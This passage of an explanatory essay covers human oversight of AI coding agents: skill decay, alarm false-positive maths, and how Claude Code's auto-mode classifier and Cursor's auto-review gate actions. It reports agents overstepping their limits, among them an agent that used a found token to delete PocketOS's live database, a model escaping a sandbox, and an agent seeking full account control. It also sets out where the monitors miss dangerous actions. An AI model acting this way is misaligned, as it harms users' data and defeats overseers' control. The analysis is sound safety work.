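U is the value of the action to the human, and β measures how error-prone she is. For a harmful action U is negative, so the probability that she allows it stays below one half however large β becomes. The testers allowed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, a rate no value of β can produce. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, so the approach can model people like these testers, but it does not guarantee in general that a robot should defer to them.

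In the game, the human judges each proposal while the robot waits. It is therefore a model of continuous review more than of the ability to intervene. The example needs only one more number to cover both. If the overseer catches a share *c* of harmful actions, and catching one prevents or repairs a share *r* of the harm, the average result is

4 + 5 × c × r.

Under review, *r* is 1 because nothing has happened yet, and the testers' catch rate again gives an average of 4.68. An overseer who finds 60% of harmful actions, but only the next day, gets an average of 7 if she can repair all the damage. If she can repair less than about 23% of it, she does worse than the testers, even though she catches more than four times as many harmful actions.

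### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with login credentials. It found an access token, used it to try to fix the problem, and deleted a storage volume that held the company's real data. Some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

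Nobody on standby could have understood and stopped this in nine seconds, and a control that takes up to 35 seconds might also have been too slow. A required approval would have come in time, but The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reports that there was none. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, concluded that the instructions a company writes for its agent are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real safeguards belong in the infrastructure.

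Railway already had such a safeguard on its website, but not in its API, the interface that the agent and other programs use. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the API took effect at once. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task needed. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help after losing a volume, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

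Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days, apparently in full, although early reports had said that months of it were gone. The recovery could not undo the 30 hours the rental firms had lost. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. With that delay in place, an overseer who checked the account once a day would have been quick enough.

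### What makes late detection good enough

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as making "the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast. A company can do this in several ways, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | What it gives the overseer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A copy to restore | The agent's access extends to the backup |
| Sandbox | Mistakes affect only a test environment | The agent finds a way out |
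| Staged release | Only a few customers get the new version at first | A few people are enough to do serious harm |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Time to notice and cancel it | Nobody looks before the time runs out |

After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for code that its models write, but the September model still found a gap in the sandbox.

These measures would help the shop only partly. Releasing the new version to one visitor in a hundred would make a theft of customers' addresses less likely, but one visitor could still copy every address, and reversing change 137 would not undo that. Delaying the release would help more, if the programmer used the time to check the new version.

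In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A compensatable action can't be undone, but people can make up for its effects, for example by sending a correction after an announcement with the wrong date. The researchers built a prototype that labels each action this way so that users know which kind of recovery is possible. They tested it with 37 people, who used both the prototype and an ordinary chat interface, each of which replayed an agent's work. With the prototype, people felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more. The agent's results were the same in both conditions, so the experiment does not show that people would repair more damage with the prototype. Trusting an equally good agent more could also make them less watchful.

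### The few actions that cannot be undone

Anthropic estimated from its February data that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in the sample.

The estimate is rough. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The staff often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. They also looked at each action in isolation, so they would miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. The sample gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated edits to files, which probably makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would in a count of tasks. At 0.8%, an afternoon of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If irreversible actions were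 spread at random, about 80% of such afternoons would include at least one.

A share this small can still account for most of the harm. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 actions are irreversible and all actions are equally likely to go wrong. If a reversible mistake costs $10 to repair and an irreversible one costs $10,000, the 8 irreversible actions account for 89% of the expected cost. They account for more than half whenever an irreversible mistake costs over 124 times as much as a reversible one. These prices are invented, but losing a customer database can easily cost that much more than making a bad edit.

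A company could therefore let the agent run and require approval only for actions that cannot be undone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it, recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, including for system resets and the deletion of critical records. The programmer would then answer one or two prompts in an afternoon instead of 200, and could spend ten minutes on each. But it is not always obvious which actions should require approval. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible on the website and permanent through the API. Change 137 would probably not require approval, because it is a file edit, which anyone can reverse.

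## Does the skill to intervene last if it is rarely used?

If the shop's programmer approves only the few actions that nobody can undo, the agent writes and repairs nearly all the code. After a year she still has her stop key and her backups, but she may be worse at telling whether a line of code is a duplicate. She would have to relearn that skill if she lost it, whereas she can catch up on an afternoon's work by reading the log.

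### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants whose operators had once controlled the process by hand. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including dealing with rare breakdowns. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but without practice he comes to overshoot and correct as an inexperienced operator does. He then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

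Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Bainbridge finally considered what happens when a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks him to check it. If the machine weighs more factors than he can, and does so faster, he can't follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, though the company had already found his judgment inadequate for making the decision. She concluded that he "has been given an impossible task". She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending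 on training, because their operators intervene least.

Strauch reviewed the argument in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and found that later accidents supported it, including one to which pilots' lack of manual practice contributed. The takeover experiments described earlier also support it. But Bainbridge overstated the case against monitoring when she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Detection in vigilance experiments fell by about 10% in that time. Checking a decision can also be much easier than making it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could expose the refund defect with one charge and one refund, however good the agent was at programming. The evidence on whether skills fade varies by skill.

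### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different automatic systems switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, but only two said they ever practiced with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls.

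The pilots' manual flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. When they flew toward the airport without either aid, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases and from the assigned altitude in 5.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them had been practicing, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, most of them by miles, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

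The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced faults in the instruments. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong with a faulty altimeter, but five did not compare it with the working ones, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

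This fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. In their own study, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots and no comparison group, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. False airspeed readings might confuse even a pilot in constant practice.

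The pattern is still worrying for oversight, because the pilots usually noticed the trouble but struggled to work out what it was and what to do. A programmer who is out of practice will probably still know how to stop the agent. She is more likely to have trouble deciding whether change 137 is a reason to stop it.

### Endoscopists and AI

Endoscopists search the colon with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 very experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the AI was on for some days and off for others, and they found at least one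 in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

Lost skill might not be the cause, though. Poland suspended its national screening program midway through the study, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

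Patients in the second period may simply have had fewer adenomas. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, but on days with AI the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed with the waiting lists. They later called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

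A larger study has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

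Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them may have been temporary. That would fit Osmani's idea about habits, since a doctor used to waiting for a highlighted box may search less actively when no box appears. However, the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is not very reassuring, because it is too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI had also not helped these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

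### Programmers and lawyers

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes losing a skill from failing to acquire one. Most experiments with programmers study the failure to acquire skills. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks lowered scores on a later skills test by 17%. The paper also reports that people who had used AI without restrictions failed 77% of later maintenance tasks when working without it, compared with 39% for people who had used AI with structured support. The shop's programmer would have to do similar work after stopping her agent.

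How people use AI seems to matter a great deal to their skills. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked the AI for explanations still learned, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. Participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Yao also followed 10,419 competitive programmers. Those whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved slightly more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among people who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Yao inferred AI use from the records and did not observe it directly.

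For people who already have the skill, the results are more encouraging. Yao describes a three-month experiment on patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, after which the lawyers did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), the experiment covered 133 lawyers, and the seniors' advantage was 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average lawyer above two-thirds of the others. Yao also cites a call center study in which workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before first using it.

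These lawyers and call-center workers kept doing their jobs with help from AI. An overseer who lets an agent run for months does much less of the work, so her skills may fade faster than theirs. None of these studies followed programmers who had stopped coding and only supervised agents.

### Testing equipment that stands idle

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that nobody uses until an emergency. A backup generator can break without anyone noticing until the power goes out. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and someone tests the generator every T years and repairs any fault. The chance that it is broken t years after a test is about λt, as long as that number is small. Averaged over the time between tests, the chance that it fails when needed is

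(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With 0.1 faults a year, testing every two years gives 0.1 × 2 / 2, or 10%, and testing every six months gives 0.1 × 0.5 / 2, or 2.5%. The approximation is slightly too high for the two-year interval, where the exact figure is 9.4%.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it finds only 80% of them, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the generator after ten years. With tests every six months, the average chance of failure becomes

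0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.12.

Monthly tests would lower this only to about 10%. Once tests are reasonably frequent, finding other kinds of fault helps more than repeating the same test more often.

The formula applies to an overseer only by analogy, with a lost skill as the fault and a drill as the test. Nobody has measured λ for people who supervise AI agents. Skills also fade gradually, while the formula treats the generator as either working or broken. A drill can also teach the people it tests, but if they know it is coming, they can prepare and appear readier than they are. And a company with two generators can hope they won't fail together, but two programmers who have relied on the same agent for a year may have lost the same skills.

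In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) reject treating people as machine parts and argue that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. Unlike a generator, a programmer might improvise a repair, and a drill that tests only whether she follows the standard procedure would not measure that ability.

### Drills, unaided work and rotation

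Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. Operators can learn how a plant behaves from a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to be trained in general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses.

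Drills on a few familiar faults may do little good. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faults no better than the others. Seven pilots are too few to show that such training is useless. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few standard failures. The shop could do better by breaking a copy of its software in a different way each time and having the programmer find and repair the damage without the agent. This would give the programmer practice in diagnosis, which the pilots found hardest.

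Regular work without AI has wide support, including from Mitchell and colleagues and from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study. But the Polish study gives reason to doubt that such practice is enough to preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, a far larger share than most companies would schedule. Either their skill declined despite this practice, or the study provides no evidence of a problem for unaided practice to solve.

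One possible explanation is that the doctors got too little feedback, since an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may never find out. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline. A programmer gets quicker feedback, because badly repaired code often fails a test. Fixing real bugs without the agent for one afternoon every two weeks would take 5% of her working time, but she would have to turn off all of its help. Eleven of the 16 pilots practiced with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep their instrument skills sharp.

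Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or versions of the same task with and without AI. Moving someone from watching one agent to watching another may relieve boredom, but it won't maintain their coding skills. Rotation preserves skill only if one of the tasks involves doing the work. In a team of ten where one person codes without AI each week, everyone gets about five such weeks a year, with nine weeks between them. It is unknown whether that is often enough, and a company with one programmer can't rotate.

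### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will get used to agents, arguing that agents are improving too quickly for anyone to adapt.

This reply understates how strong the objection is for experienced workers. The senior lawyers, the call-center workers and perhaps the Norwegian endoscopists performed well once they no longer had AI. Students may benefit too. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that University of Minnesota law students who used AI early in a project still benefited later, after they had stopped using it.

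But people can adapt only to problems they notice. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed. The programmer who intervenes once a year has one chance a year to find out. She may also adapt by giving up the old skill and getting better at something else, such as writing clear instructions. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless unless people still need the old skill when the AI fails, as she does if others rely on her to intervene.

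Newcomers are a separate problem because they have not yet learned the skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI may stunt the skills junior engineers need to validate AI-written code. It also cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025. AI may not be the only cause. But if fewer people start out as programmers, and those who do write less code themselves, companies will have trouble finding overseers who learned the work by doing it.

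### Does continuous review preserve the skill?

Even an overseer who reviews everything, and so sees the work every day, may lose the skill to intervene, according to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026. It asks when a lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI would lose the judgment that comes from having written hundreds of them. No experiment described here compares people who review everything with people who only step in.

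The pilots provide some indirect evidence that following along helps. Those whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors without the flight computer (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work closely on ordinary flights and so lost practice. But the researchers measured mind wandering only in the simulator, and a pilot who concentrates poorly would do worse there even with no loss of skill.

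Results are less favorable when people check with AI's help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which AI improved people's accuracy while they used it, but their accuracy on new items right after using it declined over the following weeks. The paper cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Whether reviewers keep the skill probably depends largely on what they do during review. Yao notes that people can learn from work they delegate if they critique it and still put in the effort. A programmer who devises a test to expose a possible defect practices diagnosis, while one who approves 200 prompts by reflex practices very little. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they were. Reviewers also need to learn which errors they missed, and planting errors in the work is one way to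 show them.

Even a careful reviewer who refuses a change before it takes effect gets no practice at halting a running agent or repairing the damage it has done. The programmer could read every change for a year and still not know how to restore the shop's database from a backup.

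## Can alarms and automatic checks tell people when to step in?

Even if the shop's programmer keeps up her skills, she can use them only if she knows that change 137 needs attention. A reviewer would see the change anyway, but an overseer busy with other work learns of it only if something triggers an alert, which may not happen for a long time, if at all. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by the co-founder of a security company, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

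### Police patrols and fire alarms

The US Congress has a similar problem because it delegates work to government agencies that know far more about that work than legislators do. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* summarizes two ways of overseeing such agencies, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to monitor agencies, such as access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and responds to their complaints.

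McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend a lot of time, much of it on decisions that no voter minds. With alarms, the people affected do the watching, and legislators can turn to the decisions those people care about. A Congress that seldom patrols may therefore still hold agencies to account. Anthropic makes much the same argument against approving every action.

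One part of the argument transfers badly, because it assumes that legislators want to be re-elected. A legislator loses little from a harm that no voter notices, but a customer whose address leaks may suffer without learning why. The shop's customers would also be a poor alarm for change 137, because they would complain only after someone had misused their data, and whoever can now read the addresses has no reason to complain.

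The main objection to fire alarms is that whoever raises the alarm may mislead. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, list three ways for a legislator to find out what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, but that uses up the time she meant to save by delegating. She can rely on the agency's own report, but the agency may withhold inconvenient facts. Or she can listen to an informed third party, but that party may misrepresent the facts to serve its own interests. If she can't tell good actions from bad ones, her power to reward and punish is useless, and delegating means giving up control. Lupia and McCubbins still think alarms can work if she knows what the informant stands to gain and can design rules that discourage lying.

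The programmer has the same three sources. She can read the changes, the agent can ask her about them, or something else can alert her, such as a failed test, a security scanner or a second AI model. If the company that makes a scanner listens to its customers, it will tend to make the scanner raise too few alarms, because customers complain quickly about false alarms, while nobody may ever report a problem the scanner missed.

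### Why most alarms can be false

Even an honest and accurate alarm is usually wrong when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 1% of them, or 999, set it off too. The share of alarms that are real is

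90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, and the alarm goes off for a share *s* of harmful actions and a share *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *s* fixed at 90%, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Harmful actions | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Alarms for each real one |
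|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 112 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 2 |

If the agent becomes ten times safer and nobody improves the alarm, the programmer will get 112 alarms for each real one, up from about 12. As errors become rarer, reviewers find them harder to spot and have less reason to believe any given alarm.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be worth using. Over an afternoon of 200 actions, it would go off about twice, and a real alarm would come about once every five or six afternoons. If the programmer spent 10.8 minutes on each alarm, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did when they resolved a silent defect, she would need about 24 minutes an afternoon, compared with 200 minutes to approve every action. But she has to keep taking the alarms seriously even after many false ones.

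### What unreliable alarms do to people

Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed problems to reduce reliance.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. If the programmer did this with an alarm that is right 8% of the time, and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones at a glance, she would answer only 8% of the real ones. The alarm goes off for 90% of harmful actions, so she would respond to about 7% of all harmful actions. Anthropic's testers did about as badly after 50 prompts.

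In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared an aid that gave many false alarms with one that missed many problems. The false alarms hurt people's overall performance more. They reduced both compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). This is compatible with the finding by Foroughi and colleagues that people overlook an automated system's misses more often than its false alarms, because that study measured whether people noticed a particular failure. A false alarm is easy to notice, but it hurts performance later, when people stop believing the alarm.

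People do not always stop believing an alarm that is often wrong. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined almost 500 alerts from real operations that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, but found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts at centers where false ones were more common. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar, so they could judge an alert quickly. But the programmer would have to reconstruct what the agent was doing, which suggests that an alarm should show her the line of code and the rule it may break.

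*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people did worse with an alarm or similar aid than with none when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability also mattered more when people were busy, apparently because they relied on even a poor aid to save effort for their other work.

The 70% figure is hard to apply to rare events. The alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate classifies about 99% of actions correctly, mostly by staying silent when nothing is wrong. It therefore passes the threshold easily, even though 92% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would score even higher, at 99.9%. Anyone choosing an alarm for an AI agent therefore needs to know its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately.

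Chemical plants have long had to estimate how reliably people respond to alarms. In layer of protection analysis, a method for judging whether a plant has enough independent safeguards, engineers usually assume that the alarm and the operator together will fail one time in ten. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in 10 years, they may count on this safeguard to reduce that to once in 100 years. They make this assumption only if the fault that causes the overflow can't also disable the alarm, the operator has enough time to respond, and the right response is clear and practiced.

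A failure rate of one in ten is a demanding standard because it covers every step from the sensor to the closing of a valve. If there are six independent steps, each must succeed about 98% of the time for all six to succeed 90% of the time. An alarm about change 137 could hardly be credited with the same reliability, since the programmer would first have to find out what was wrong, and no procedure could tell her in advance what to do.

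### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic set out in its March article how auto mode decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead without a prompt.

Claude Code first sorts the agent's actions. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows code formatting. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

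The classifier is itself an AI model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent proposes to run), but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It leaves out the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate filter checks the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

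The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls, so if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic tested including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overreached. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

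The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block, under instructions to lean toward blocking. If it chooses to block, it then reasons through the same material before making a final decision.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, which cover destroying data or sending it elsewhere, weakening security, using code or credentials that the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review or disrupting other people's work. It also has to judge whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorize the agent to delete versions of the code on a shared server. Anthropic's August article describes a case at the company in which the classifier caught Claude trying to assign a role with full control of the account after someone had asked for read-only access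 to billing data.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. The user often isn't told about the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or ends the session if it has no way to ask anyone.

Auto mode mostly replaces the overseer and only occasionally calls her in. If an ordinary alarm flags 83% of harmful actions and a person must then notice, understand, decide and act, with a 90% chance of success at each step, only about 54% of harmful actions are stopped. An automatic block needs none of those steps, so it stops the full 83%. False alarms also do less damage, because the agent can usually try again without the user's attention.

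Anthropic found that adding the second stage reduced false blocks but let more overreaching actions through. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. In an afternoon of 200 actions, false blocks would fall from 17 to about one. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be justified, compared with about 17% of blocks when both stages are used.

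The return to manual approval is the trigger for a person to step in. An agent that has been blocked three times in a row is much more likely to be doing something wrong than an agent picked at random, so the programmer should have better reason to look closely than Anthropic's testers had. But she may have been away for hours and would have to work out what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic has not reported how well people judge the approval prompts they get at this point.

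None of this helps much with change 137, because it is an edit to a file in the project folder and never reaches the classifier. The programmer gets another chance to catch it if the agent then tries to publish the new version without authorization, which the default rules cover. If she told the agent beforehand to publish at five o'clock, there is no obvious reason for the classifier to flag it.

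### How much harm gets through

In Anthropic's flagged sessions, serious unintended harm was less common in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% versus 6.3%), but users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomized comparison. The rates also depend on how many sessions were flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer.

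Something like this could have happened. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to be flagged. But it also has more chances for harm, which would make auto mode's lower rate more impressive. Publishing the number of sessions and flagged sessions in each mode would help separate these effects. For now, auto mode's clear lead over the testers suggests that it probably reduces harm, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 doesn't reliably show by how much.

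Anthropic has also published several miss rates for the classifier:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach by agents at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data elsewhere | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The real cases matter most, and Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on them "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. If that overreach was subtler, the true miss rate is probably higher.

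In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user can easily clarify what she meant, which is a good reason to ask her when the action is irreversible.

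Artificial tests have a different weakness, because their results depend on how testers generate the attacks. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. Apollo's attacks are also deliberately harder than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% is no better as an estimate for ordinary work.

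Anthropic also commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so the test provides very little evidence of what the classifier adds.

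Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, warned that the classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little context about the environment. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used an access token it had found. Auto mode might have stopped it before it reached the database, because the default rules block an agent that goes looking for credentials. But nothing in the deletion command itself would have indicated to a classifier that deletions through Railway's API were permanent.

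### Another company's automatic reviewer

Cursor, the coding agent involved in the PocketOS deletion, now has its own automatic reviewer, which is on by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a small AI model that checks actions before they run, is more lenient when less is at stake, and sends the agent an explanation when it blocks something. As in Claude Code, many routine actions skip this check.

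The main difference is what the reviewer can examine. A command to run a script may be safe or dangerous depending on the script, so Cursor's reviewer can open files and search the project before it decides. Anthropic's classifier has to rely on what the agent wrote earlier in the session. Cursor's approach gives the reviewer more context but could also expose it to instructions an attacker has hidden in a file, which is the danger Anthropic wanted to avoid. Neither company has published a test that compares the two designs on the same actions.

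To test the reviewer, Gomes and McPeak's team labeled 6,122 actions, mostly from about 12 hours of Cursor developers' own sessions, and generated artificial cases for dangers that are rare in normal work. They also ran the same case repeatedly to look for unstable decisions, such as allowing an action six times out of ten. An agent may retry a blocked action, and if each decision were independent, that reviewer would let the action through at least once in three attempts about 94% of the time. Cursor treats such cases as a sign that the reviewer's instructions are unclear and tightens them.

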